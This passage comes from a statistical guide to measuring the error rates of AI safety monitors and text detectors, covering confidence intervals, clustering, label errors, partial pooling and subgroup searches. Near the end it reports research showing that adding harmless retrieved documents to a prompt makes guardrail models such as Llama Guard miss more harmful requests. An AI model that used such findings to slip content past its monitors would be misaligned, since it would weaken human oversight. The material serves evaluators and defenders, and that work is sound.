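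The 3 in the formula depends on the confidence level. It becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that a pilot study may call for a level other than 95%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval corresponds to 3.7, because only 2.5% of the probability lies above it. If a monitor makes no errors on 48 items, the upper limit is therefore about 6% using the one-sided limit or 7.4% using the two-sided interval, and a table of error rates should specify which one it uses.

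Drug-safety analysts also apply the rule within subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of age and gender groups in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining the resulting limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose that a monitor makes no errors on 48 items in each of five conditions. The weighted average of the five upper limits is 6%, but the 240 items together give an upper limit of 1.2% for that mix of conditions. If all five true rates were 6%, the chance of seeing no errors in the 240 items would be about 3 in 10 million. An operator who reweights conditions to match local traffic should therefore combine the estimated rates and calculate a new interval for the result.

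### Sample size for a chosen precision

To plan a test, an evaluator can solve the Wald formula for n. Estimating a rate near p to within d on either side requires

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 harmless items. The table gives the number of items needed for three expected rates. Its last column shows how many items, with no errors among them, would put the one-sided 95% upper limit at the expected rate.

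| Expected rate | Items for ± half the rate | Items for ± a quarter of the rate | Items needed if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,058 | 12,232 | 598 |
| 1% | 1,522 | 6,085 | 299 |
| 5% | 292 | 1,168 | 59 |

The Wald formula is good enough for planning because these samples should contain about 15 errors or more, but the evaluator should report the result with a better interval, such as the Wilson interval. With 15 errors in 1,522 items, the Wilson interval is 0.60% to 1.62%, which is asymmetric around the observed rate of 0.99%.

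A good monitor can easily fail a test that uses the much smaller numbers in the last column, because a single error is enough to fail it. A monitor with a true error rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of making at least one error on 299 items. An evaluator who wants to show that a rate is below 1% should therefore collect considerably more than 299 items.

These requirements are for one condition, so ten conditions with rates near 1% would need about 15,000 harmless items in total, unless the evaluator uses data from some conditions to help estimate the rates in others. Measuring miss rates requires a separate sample of harmful items. Miss rates are often higher than false-positive rates, and users may accept less precise estimates of them. For example, 323 harmful items are enough to measure a miss rate of 30% to within five percentage points.

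### Clustered items

These formulas assume that errors on different items are independent. But passages from one document usually share a style and subject, and prompts built from one template share most of their words. A monitor that wrongly flags one of them is more likely to wrongly flag the others, so each additional item from the same source provides less information than an item from a different source would.

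Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose that every source contributes m items, and that ρ is the correlation between errors on two items from the same source. For a single item, the variance of the error count is v = p(1 − p). For m items it is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv

where the second term adds up the covariances between pairs of items. Independent items would have a variance of only mv. Dividing one by the other gives

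design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. With five prompts from each user and a within-user correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the required sample rises from the 1,522 items in the table to about 3,350.

Chen removed exact duplicates from the test data, but not prompts that ask the same question about different articles of a law. If such similarities produced a hypothetical design effect of 2, the 238 harmless prompts would provide only as much information as 119 independent ones. At the same observed rate, the upper limit of the Wilson interval would rise from 2.3% to 3.9%.

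Whether items form clusters can depend on how the evaluator defines the conditions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a prompt classifier from Astroware AI, uses a benchmark with about 29,000 items in 17 languages, many of them translations of the same English prompts. Translation creates no clusters within the results for a single language, but pooling ten languages can put ten versions of a prompt in the same sample. A monitor that flags the French version will probably flag the Spanish one too.

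The simplest remedy is to keep one item from each source. In their chest X-ray study, Sutariya and Petersen kept one image per patient, choosing the one with the most disease labels to reduce the risk of label errors. A random choice seems safer for estimating error rates, because their rule skews the sample towards images that show more disease.

An evaluator who wants to keep all the items can use a cluster bootstrap. This method draws whole sources at random, with replacement, until it has as many sources as the original sample. It then computes the error rate on all their items, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the 95% confidence interval. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual items, so it would treat five prompts from one user as five independent observations.

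The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few sources and useless with no errors, because every resample then also has none. With no errors, the evaluator can instead apply the rule of three to the number of sources. If 48 users contribute five harmless prompts each and the monitor flags none of them, the rule gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of users who would have any prompt flagged in such a test. Because every user contributes the same number of prompts, the error rate per prompt can't be higher than that share. This limit is cautious, but it requires no estimate of ρ.

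### Errors in the labels

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for wrong labels, and at low error rates a few wrong labels can matter more. Chen's two annotators had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.91, which means they disagreed on 4% to 5% of prompts if the two classes were roughly balanced. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements, but even if that reviewer was right nine times out of ten, the remaining label errors would be about as common as the reported false positives.

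*HaloGuard 1.0* shows how much relabelling can change a result. On English benchmarks, correcting the labels lowered the miss rate of the smaller of its two classifiers from 0.095 to 0.031 and its false-positive rate from 0.043 to 0.032. The corrections came from a review of 1,420 of the classifier's apparent failures against the developer's own written safety policy. The review found that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false positives. Some corrections are convincing, such as rejecting the label "harmful" for a request for a joke about men. Others are more debatable, such as treating a question in Spanish about stalking photos on Facebook as safe because the photos are public.

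This procedure favours the classifier in two ways. The developer generated the training data from the same policy, so the classifier had learned the standard that the review applied. The review also covered only cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed, so it could not find errors on prompts that both got wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the corrected figures as conservative because the review did not reach every failure, but they are conservative only if the labels that the classifier agreed with are correct.

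An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A benchmark labels 1,000 prompts harmful and 1,000 harmless. A monitor misses 95 of those labelled harmful and flags 43 of those labelled harmless. A review finds that 73 of the 95 apparent misses were harmless, and moving them to the harmless group reduces the false-positive rate from 4.3% to 4.0%. But suppose that 40 of the 905 flagged prompts labelled harmful are also harmless. Those are false positives too, so the true rate is 7.5%. A reviewer would have to check a random sample of all the prompts to find such errors, preferably without seeing the monitor's verdicts.

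HaloGuard's published false-positive rate fell by more than in this example, and the report attributes nearly all of the fall to the larger number of harmless prompts. If the rates came from one pooled test set, that would require about five harmful prompts for every harmless one. More likely, the rates are averages over several benchmarks, like the report's headline accuracy score. Such an average isn't calculated from a single count, so an evaluator can't apply a binomial interval to it directly.

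If the labellers' accuracy is known, an evaluator can correct for it without relabelling everything. The Rogan–Gladen correction, from epidemiology, starts with the observation that the share of items labelled harmful includes both harmful items that the labellers recognised and harmless ones that they mislabelled. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

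where sensitivity and specificity are the labellers' success rates on harmful and harmless items. This corrects the base rate. The same algebra corrects the monitor's error rates. Let u be the share of items labelled harmless that are really harmful, and v the share of items labelled harmful that are really harmless. If the monitor flags a share F of the items labelled harmless and a share D of those labelled harmful, then

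false-positive rate = ((1 − v)F − uD)/(1 − u − v)

miss rate = 1 − ((1 − u)D − vF)/(1 − u − v)

Suppose that labellers recognise 90% of harmful items and 98% of harmless ones, and label 10% of all items harmful. The true base rate is then 9.1%. About 18% of the items labelled harmful are actually harmless (v), and about 1% of those labelled harmless are actually harmful (u). A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1% and a true miss rate of 5% would appear to have a false-positive rate of 1.9% and a miss rate of 22%. Most of its apparent misses would be harmless items with the wrong label.

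The correction assumes that the labellers and the monitor make mistakes independently, given an item's true status. If both tend to fail on the same difficult items, the corrected rates will be too low and can even be negative. The interval also has to allow for uncertainty in u and v, which the evaluator usually estimates from a small expert-checked sample.

Labels are often least reliable in the conditions where the monitor itself has trouble. A labeller who sees a truncated message or a blurred image is missing the same information as the monitor. Rare languages cause a similar problem. The HaloGuard developers used a language model to check whether translated harmful prompts kept their original intent. In a pilot with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. The sample is small, but an exact interval for the rejection rate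 runs from 83% to 99.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't reliably correct for such labels, because a specificity near 3% makes its denominator at most 0.03, so a small error in the inputs changes the estimate greatly.

An evaluator therefore needs separate values of u and v for each condition. The monitor in the example above could have a true miss rate of 5% in every condition and still appear to miss 22% in a condition with poor labels.

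## Estimating many conditions at once

An evaluator who crosses several properties of the input soon has too few items for each combination. The six length bands, ten languages and five subjects of the earlier example make 300 cells, so even a test with 6,000 harmful items would average only 20 per cell, with fewer in the rare ones. Herlihy and colleagues had this problem with hospital records. Their sample of 5,000 diabetes patients had 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Crossing gender, age and race gave 32 cells, of which eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

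Evaluators often drop conditions with few test items or merge them into an "other" category, and either choice can hide a condition in which the monitor fails. Reporting a separate rate for each condition keeps such failures visible, but rates based on few items are imprecise. If a monitor misses 8 of 20 harmful items, its observed miss rate is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 22% to 61%.

### Partial pooling

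Partial pooling estimates each cell's rate partly from its own data and partly from the other cells. Suppose that the cell with 8 misses is one of 30 similar cells, each with 20 harmful items, and that the average miss rate over all of them is 20%. The observed rates differ between cells partly by luck. If their standard deviation is 12 percentage points, their variance is 0.0144. Sampling alone would produce a variance of about 0.2 × 0.8/20 = 0.008. The remaining 0.0064 reflects real differences between the cells, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The cell's own data then get the weight

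0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.008) = 0.44

and the average of the cells gets the other 0.56. The estimate is 0.44 × 40% + 0.56 × 20%, or about 29%. A larger cell with the same observed rate would move less:

| Harmful items in the cell | Sampling variance | Weight on the cell's own rate | Estimate when the observed rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.17 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.44 | 29% |
| 80 | 0.002 | 0.76 | 35% |
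| 320 | 0.0005 | 0.93 | 39% |

Partial pooling deliberately biases each estimate towards the average to reduce noise. In the example, the typical (root-mean-square) error over the 30 cells is 8.9 points with separate estimates, 8.0 points if every cell gets the average, and 6.0 points with partial pooling.

Survey statisticians have used this weighted average since the 1970s to estimate figures for small districts. The standard version, the Fay–Herriot model, replaces the overall average with a prediction from the cell's known characteristics, so the estimate for a cell of short Spanish messages moves towards the rate expected for such messages. The model assumes that a cell's observed rate is normally distributed around its true rate, which is a poor approximation for a cell of 20 items. It also assumes that the true rates are normally distributed around the predictions. Kawano, Li and Parker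 (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that both assumptions matter most in the smallest cells.

A cell without errors causes the same problem here as in the Wald interval. If the evaluator calculates the cell's sampling variance from the cell's own rate, the variance is zero and the cell gets a weight of 1. Calculating the variance from all cells together, as in the example, avoids this.

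### Methods and their assumptions

Counting errors ignores how far each score is from the threshold. A harmless message that scores just below the threshold counts as correct, the same as one that scores far below it, even though the near miss suggests that similar messages will cause false alarms. Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, use the scores themselves. They fit a statistical model to the distribution of scores given an item's true class, its subgroup and other known properties. Subgroups that share an attribute, such as an age band, also share part of the fit. A subgroup's estimated false-positive rate is the share of its fitted distribution of harmless scores that lies above the threshold, which can exceed zero even if the sample contains no false alarms.

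Miller and colleagues first tested this on a simulated population of five million people with scores for cardiovascular risk, drawing samples of 1,000 to 10,000. In each of six versions of the simulation, at least one of their models estimated AUROC, precision and the false-positive rate more accurately than separate estimates did. This is a generous standard, because an evaluator has to choose a model without knowing the true rates. The method also did better in a second test, which used samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients. In both tests, the estimates improved most for the smallest groups.

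The method can also make estimates worse. In the two simulations where attributes interacted, the simplest model left out the interactions, and its AUROC estimates were much less accurate than separate estimates. Miller and colleagues recommend a check that exposed this failure, which compares how well the shared model and a curve fitted to the subgroup alone predict held-out scores. Where the shared model does worse, the evaluator should revise it or return to separate estimates. The check is worth running, but it has the least data in the cells whose estimates rely most on data from other cells. It also measures fit across the whole distribution, while a false-positive rate near 1% depends on the extreme upper tail.

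Herlihy and colleagues model the error rates directly, so their structured regression also works for a monitor that returns only verdicts. For a cell of short Spanish messages about medicine, the model adds the effects of being short, Spanish and medical to a baseline, plus an adjustment for that cell. It can also include explanatory variables, such as audio quality in a test of speech recognition. The lasso fits the model by minimising the squared gaps between fitted and observed rates plus a penalty on the size of the effects. With no penalty it reproduces the separate estimates, and with a very large one it gives every cell the same rate. They choose a value in between by cross-validation, which tests each candidate penalty on held-out data.

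To test the regression, they treated the results on 73,988 hospital admissions as the true values and drew 20 samples of 5,000. The regression's estimates were substantially more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods, the James–Stein estimator from the 1950s and 1960s and empirical Bayes (essentially the calculation in the example above), were about as accurate. Model-based metrics did clearly worse than all three, and their intervals missed the true values too often. Miller and colleagues had reported gains from model-based metrics on the same dataset with a different classifier and different groups, so the advantage of modelling scores seems to depend heavily on such details. An evaluator who has only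 counts can get most of the available improvement from the empirical Bayes calculation.

The regression can also test whether two conditions compound each other. An evaluator can fit one model in which the effects of length and language add up and another that includes their interaction, then check whether the second fits significantly better. Herlihy and colleagues did this for race and gender, using 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, transcribed by five commercial systems. Treating every recording as independent gave strong evidence of an interaction, but averaging each speaker's results first left none. Ignoring clustering can therefore produce spurious findings about combinations of conditions.

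*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) models the observed rate in a cell with n items as normally distributed around the cell's true rate, with variance σ²/n. It treats each true rate as a sum of random effects. One effect is shared by all cells, one by all cells with the same language, one by all cells with the same length, and so on, down to an effect specific to each cell. Each kind of effect has its own variance. If error rates differ a lot between languages but little between lengths, the language effects get a large variance, and the estimate for short Spanish messages draws mainly on data from the other Spanish cells.

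Their method chooses these variances by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate (the "SURE" in its name), which estimates the average squared error without knowing the true rates. It adds up the squared gaps between fitted and observed rates, then adds a penalty for fits that respond strongly to the data, since those also follow the noise. It needs no held-out items, which is useful when a cell has only 20 items.

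SureMap was more accurate than separate estimates, complete pooling and structured regression on diabetes records and on a language model's predictions of income from census data. On speech recognition, it roughly matched a James–Stein estimator, and complete pooling did best when data were extremely scarce. The comparison excluded groups with fewer than 40 people or recordings in the full data, because their true rates were too uncertain, so it gives little evidence about the rarest groups. The common σ² is also a strong assumption for error rates, because the variance per item, p(1 − p), is about nine times as large at a rate of 10% as at 1%.

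The largest gains came from combining results across organisations. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian data and evaluated it separately in 50 other states and territories, using a tenth of the available data. Adding results from the other places typically halved the error of the separate estimates, and it helped in all but two places. On clusters of speech recordings, the errors fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The method needs only the rates, the item counts and an estimate of σ² from each participant. A customer could therefore combine a vendor's table of results by condition with a small local test of the monitor, without either party sharing any messages.

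Kawano and colleagues use automatic grades as well as data from other cells. An automatic grader, such as a language model, first grades every item in a cell, and people then grade a random sample of those items. The researchers correct the cell's overall figure using the average difference between the human and automatic grades, then smooth the corrected figures across cells. On a benchmark and on conversations with deployed AI agents, where they knew every true outcome, this method gave more accurate estimates than estimating each cell separately, and the coverage of its intervals was close to the nominal level.

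The sample must be random. In a further experiment, Kawano and colleagues used conversations in which users had rated a model's responses. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A company that labels mainly the messages its monitor has flagged, or those that users complain about, has the same problem, and pooling will not correct it.

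### Fixed items and similar items

A monitor built by prompting a language model may return different verdicts on the same item, so it may be unclear what its error rate describes. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the set. NIST, the US standards institute, published the report as AI 800-3.

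The two quantities have different uncertainties. Let B be the variance of the error probability between items and W the average variance between repeated verdicts on one item. With n items and r runs on each, the variance of the estimated rate is

W/(nr) for the fixed items

B/n + W/(nr) for similar items

Suppose a monitor has a 5% error rate on 200 items, and a fifth of the total variance comes from differences between runs on the same item. Going from one run to ten reduces the standard error for those 200 items from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points. The standard error for similar items in general falls only from 1.5 to 1.4 points, because more runs do not add more items. A user who wants to know how the monitor will handle new messages in some condition needs the standard error for similar items.

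Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. These express the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of terms, which keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. Each question's difficulty is a random effect, meaning a term assumed to come from a distribution shared by all questions. An evaluator of monitors could give each condition a random effect too, which would amount to partial pooling on the log-odds scale.

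The test data were the answers of 22 language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, the mixed models gave about the same generalized accuracies as simple averages but with narrower intervals, provided the mixed model was well specified. This gain in precision was for whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the method works for a cell of 20 items. The data were also unusually rich, whereas an evaluator with only one monitor and one verdict per item cannot tell a hard item from an inconsistent verdict.

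Separating inconsistency on the same question from differences in performance between questions can help reduce errors. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about tables and one on the validity of arguments. They answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. If a monitor's errors come from inconsistency, running it several times and taking the majority verdict may remove many of them, but this won't help with items it gets wrong every time.

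### When pooling hides a bad condition

If the true miss rate in the example cell is 40%, partial pooling will estimate it at 29% on average. The model's 95% interval for 8 misses runs from 17% to 41%, which just includes the true rate. With 7 or fewer misses, it would not. Over repeated samples of 20 items, the interval contains this cell's true rate only 58% of the time. The 95% figure is an average over all the cells that the bell curve describes. A rate of 40% is two and a half standard deviations above the mean, so the interval is least reliable for the condition that most needs a warning.

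Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that shrinkage biases results towards "less disparity" and advise users to look at confidence intervals too. That helps only if the intervals account for the bias. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of methods for estimating test scores in small groups of students, found in simulations that a standard hierarchical model gave efficient estimates but overconfident intervals. A more conservative method gave wider intervals that contained the true means more often, but its estimates were somewhat less accurate.

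Pooling is riskiest when a condition differs in kind from the others. If a monitor is built on a model that handles one language very poorly, its miss rate in that language won't resemble its rates in the others. Suppose it misses 16 of 20 harmful items in that language, and the evaluator keeps the weight of 0.44 from the other cells. The pooled estimate is 47%, while the cell's own interval runs from 58% to 92%. An evaluator who prints the raw counts beside the pooled estimates can see this conflict, and should then trust the cell's own data. This check catches only gross failures. In the cell with 8 misses, the pooled estimate of 29% lies well inside the cell's own interval, so only more items can show whether the condition is bad.

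### Searching for the worst condition

Medical statisticians have long distrusted results for subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, lists the reasons: imprecise estimates, weak tests for interactions, many comparisons, and a tendency to read too much into extreme results. The same problems affect a table of a monitor's error rates by condition. If the table has enough conditions, at least one error rate will look alarming by chance, and a vendor can search for flattering ones.

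The objection is correct about raw tables. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is exactly 20% in all 30 cells, and each cell has 20 harmful items. The worst observed miss rate will then average about 40%. When the true rates are similar, the highest of many noisy estimates is usually high partly by chance, so it overstates even the worst true rate.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, have this bias. They also show that the expected variance of the observed rates equals the variance of the true rates plus the average sampling variance, so subtracting the sampling variance removes the bias, as in the pooling example. A bootstrap adds more sampling noise, which they also subtract. On census data, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences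 in a model's performance between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

Partial pooling makes the same correction for each cell. If all 30 true rates are 20%, the variance of the observed rates will be close to the 0.008 expected from sampling alone. Each cell's own data then get a weight near zero, so the estimate for the worst cell falls back to about 20%.

Pooling adjusts the estimates, but an evaluator who wants to claim that a particular condition is worse also needs a test that accounts for the number of comparisons. A cell with a true miss rate of 20% has a 3.2% chance of producing 8 or more misses in 20 items, which would be significant at the usual 5% level. Among 30 such cells, the chance that at least one has 8 or more misses is 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 30 cells is tested at the 0.17% level. The Holm–Bonferroni method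 applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, 5%/29 to the next, 5%/28 to the one after, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%, and Holm–Bonferroni finds at least as many real differences.

This correction reduces the test's power. Under the corrected limit, a 20-item cell needs 11 misses instead of 8 to be significant. A condition with a true miss rate of 40% reaches 8 misses 58% of the time but 11 misses only 13% of the time. With 80 items in the cell, the corrected test would detect that 40% rate about 85% of the time. Non-significant results in small cells are therefore weak evidence that the monitor works equally well across conditions. In their hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in miss rates between groups and concluded that the samples were too small to show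 whether the rates differed.

The number of comparisons depends on how the evaluator chose the conditions. An evaluator who picks length, language and subject beforehand and tests each value separately makes 21 comparisons. A search through every combination of one, two or three of these properties covers 461 groups. At the 5% level, the search would find about 23 significant differences even if the monitor worked equally well in every group. A search can still find failures that nobody predicted. When it does find a suspicious condition, the evaluator should collect new items from that condition and test the monitor on those alone. This second test needs no correction for the earlier search and allows a sample of several hundred items.

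The *meval* toolbox of Sutariya and Petersen implements several of these safeguards. The user sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. The program calculates a metric with its confidence interval for every remaining group, tests for differences and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It chooses which groups to display by ranking them by p-value and by the size of the difference, then adding the two ranks. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing groups to test after seeing the results, known as HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

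Sutariya and Petersen test each group against a complementary group that differs in every attribute, instead of comparing every pair of groups. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, which leaves out younger men and older women. This requires many fewer tests but makes the results harder to interpret. For a monitor, their toolbox would compare short Spanish messages with longer messages in other languages. If the monitor does badly on all short messages, it will probably appear significantly worse on short Spanish messages even if the language has no effect. Herlihy and colleagues' interaction test can separate the two explanations. The ranking also selects groups partly by the size of their observed differences, so the displayed differences will tend to be exaggerated, and correcting the p-values does not reduce them.

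The choice of metric affects what a search finds. In a test on images of skin lesions, the toolbox found significant differences between patient groups in accuracy but none in AUROC. Sutariya and Petersen attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to base rates. A classifier that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate where 1% of the items are harmful and 50% accurate where half are, so a search by accuracy can pick out conditions just because they contain more harmful items. Searching separately by false-positive rate and miss rate avoids that problem.

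Their chest X-ray study, which found the gap in false verdicts of "no finding", shows how planning can prevent small cells. They selected a test set from 41,168 images to include 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups, or as many as were available. A random sample of the same size, 1,757 images, would have had very few cases of rare diseases in the smaller groups. However, a pooled rate from such a balanced set must be reweighted before it describes a real hospital.

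Selective reporting is harder to prevent than noise, because a vendor can divide the data in several ways and publish the most favourable result. Reporting a single pooled rate doesn't solve this, because the vendor also chooses the mix of test items. An evaluator can limit both kinds of selection by naming the conditions and the minimum cell size before scoring, then publishing the error and item counts for every cell, including those too small to test. Readers who distrust the division can then merge the cells or pool them differently.

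## Experiments that degrade the input step by step

When an evaluator divides an existing test set by condition, the groups usually differ in other ways too. Short messages may come from different users than long ones or cover different subjects, so length may not be the cause of a higher error rate on short messages. To isolate the effect of a condition, the evaluator can cut or compress one set of items in graded steps and run the monitor on every version. Because the underlying items stay the same, any change in the error rate must come from the cutting or compression. These inputs are artificial, though, and a passage cut off after ten tokens may not resemble a message written to be ten tokens long.

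### Texts cut to fixed lengths

*How Short Is Too Short?* applies this design to detectors of AI-written text. Janga and Zhan took human passages from Wikipedia, AG News articles and Amazon reviews, and kept only the first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, wrote machine passages on the same topics. Three detectors scored all the texts: Binoculars, log-likelihood, and log-rank, which uses each token's rank among a language model's predictions instead of its probability.

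The experimenters first set one threshold per detector, for a nominal 5% false-positive rate on 200-token texts, and applied it at every length. They then set a separate threshold for each length, using the ranking method described earlier. The detection rates below come from these separate thresholds.

| Tokens | Binoculars, false positives at the 200-token threshold | Log-likelihood, false positives at the 200-token threshold | Binoculars, detection with a threshold per length | Log-likelihood, detection with a threshold per length |
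|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 2.0% | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

The same treatment raised one detector's false-positive rate and lowered the other's, as the length formulas predict. Log-rank behaved much like log-likelihood. At ten tokens, log-likelihood flagged machine text no more often than human text, but a buyer who looked only at false positives might still prefer it for short texts.

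Setting a separate threshold for each text length brought the false-positive rate back to 5%. Across 300 random divisions of the documents into calibration and test sets, Janga and Zhan found average rates between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. With a single threshold for all texts of 10 to 100 tokens, however, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at ten tokens and 1.4% at 100.

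Controlling for length did not remove the differences between sources. At 50 tokens, the calibrated log-likelihood threshold flagged 4.9% of human passages overall, but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from AG News. The three sources supplied about equal numbers of passages, so the rate for the third, Amazon reviews, must have been about 0.6%, and Wikipedia accounted for roughly nine in ten false alarms. A table that gives 5% for texts of this length would badly mislead someone who writes in an encyclopedic style.

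Overall detection rates also concealed differences between input conditions. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood caught 61.1% of the Llama texts and 11.5% of the Mistral texts. Binoculars did about equally well on texts from both models, but caught 85.4% of machine-written reviews and only 33.8% of machine-written Wikipedia passages. The input property that matters most besides length therefore depends on the detector.

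The experiment also departs from its design in two ways. Only 102 AG News articles had 200 tokens, so news made up a third of the human passages at the shorter lengths but 2.5% at 200. This change in sources may explain part of the jump in error rates between 200 and 100 tokens. Binoculars' rate of 19.1% at 100 tokens is well above the 12.2% that the simple length formula predicts, while its rates at shorter lengths are below the formula's predictions. Using only passages with at least 200 tokens throughout would have avoided the problem. The models also wrote new passages for each length, under a matching word limit, so the short machine texts were not shortened versions of the long ones.

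### Human writing polished by a language model

Graded editing raises a different problem because it can change an input's correct label. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) had ten language models polish each of 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier at four settings, from 10% to 75%. They then ran the commercial detector Originality.AI on 100 of the articles. It flagged 8% of the originals as AI-generated. At the 10% setting, it flagged 88% of the versions polished by Mistral or Gemma-3 and 10% of those polished by Claude 4 Sonnet.

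The setting is a poor measure of how much the models changed the text. Almohaimeed and colleagues report the overlap between each original and its polished version, which is the number of distinct words in both divided by the number in either. At the 10% setting, the average overlap was 89% for Claude, 65% for Mistral and 45% for Gemma-3. If both versions have the same number of distinct words, Claude replaced about 6% of them, Mistral 21% and Gemma-3 38%. GPT-3.5 produced nearly the same overlap at all four settings, and the detector's false-positive rate stayed at 26%.

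The error rate depends on which model the writer used as well as on the amount of rewriting. Llama 4 changed the articles about as much as Mistral did at the 10% setting, but the detector flagged 29% of Llama 4's versions and 88% of Mistral's. An operator usually cannot observe which model a writer used.

At the 75% setting, Originality.AI flagged all 100 articles that GPT-4o had polished. By the same calculation, GPT-4o had replaced more than half of the distinct words, so it is debatable whether these flags were false alarms. The results for light editing are more convincing evidence of false alarms. An evaluator should decide before the test how much editing still leaves a text "human", and measure each step by how much the text actually changed.

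### Documents added to a prompt

Chatbots often search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A monitor that reads the full prompt then receives several pages of other text along with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects guardrails, a common name among developers for monitors that screen prompts and answers. It tested three versions of Llama Guard, a family of language models trained for this task, and two general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to do the same job.

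The main test used 6,795 harmful questions. Each monitor judged every question twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages chosen by keyword search. The passages were harmless, so the correct verdict stayed the same. On average, the monitors changed their verdict on 10.9% of the questions, ranging from 3% to 24%. When they judged a model's answers with and without the passages, they changed 8.4% of their verdicts.

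This flip rate needs no labels, but it isn't an error rate. If b harmful items out of n become misses and c former misses become detections, then

flip rate = (b + c)/n

change in miss rate = (b − c)/n

On average, 72% of the flips on harmful questions were new misses, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. The direction of the flips matters because a monitor with a flip rate of 10% would have an unchanged miss rate if equal numbers of verdicts flipped each way. Llama Guard 4's verdict flipped on 24% of the questions, and about 90% of those flips were new misses, which implies that its miss rate rose by about 19 points.

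Reusing the same items also makes the estimated change in the miss rate more precise. Suppose that degrading 1,000 harmful prompts produces 80 new misses and 30 new detections. The miss rate rises by 5 points, and the formulas give a standard error of about 1.0 point. If the evaluator instead compared two separate samples of 1,000 prompts, with miss rates of 20% and 25%, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

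She and colleagues varied the number of documents from one to ten. A single document caused most of the flips, and further documents added few for most monitors. But the direction of the flips changed as documents were added. With one document, 50% of Llama Guard 3's flips on harmful questions were new misses, so its miss rate barely moved. With ten documents, the share was 75%. For Llama Guard 4, it rose from 55% to 95%. An operator who tracked only the flip rate would overlook much of the increase in misses.

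The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless questions from collections designed to provoke false alarms. The monitors changed their verdicts on about 14% of these, but only a third of the changes introduced errors, so the false-positive rate fell. Adding harmless encyclopedia text seems to move verdicts towards "safe" whatever the question, much like lowering all scores while keeping the threshold fixed. A company that tested its monitor only on ordinary harmless traffic would think that adding documents had improved it.

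The evidence on answers is weaker because She and colleagues had no labels for them. They checked 150 of the flips on answers to harmful questions by hand, 30 for each monitor, and judged that 64% had replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. They could not use this sample to calculate the miss rate on answers. They also prompted the monitors to ignore retrieved documents. This reduced the flips on harmful questions for three of the five monitors, but for four of the five, new misses made up a larger share of the remaining flips.

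### The same prompts after a model update

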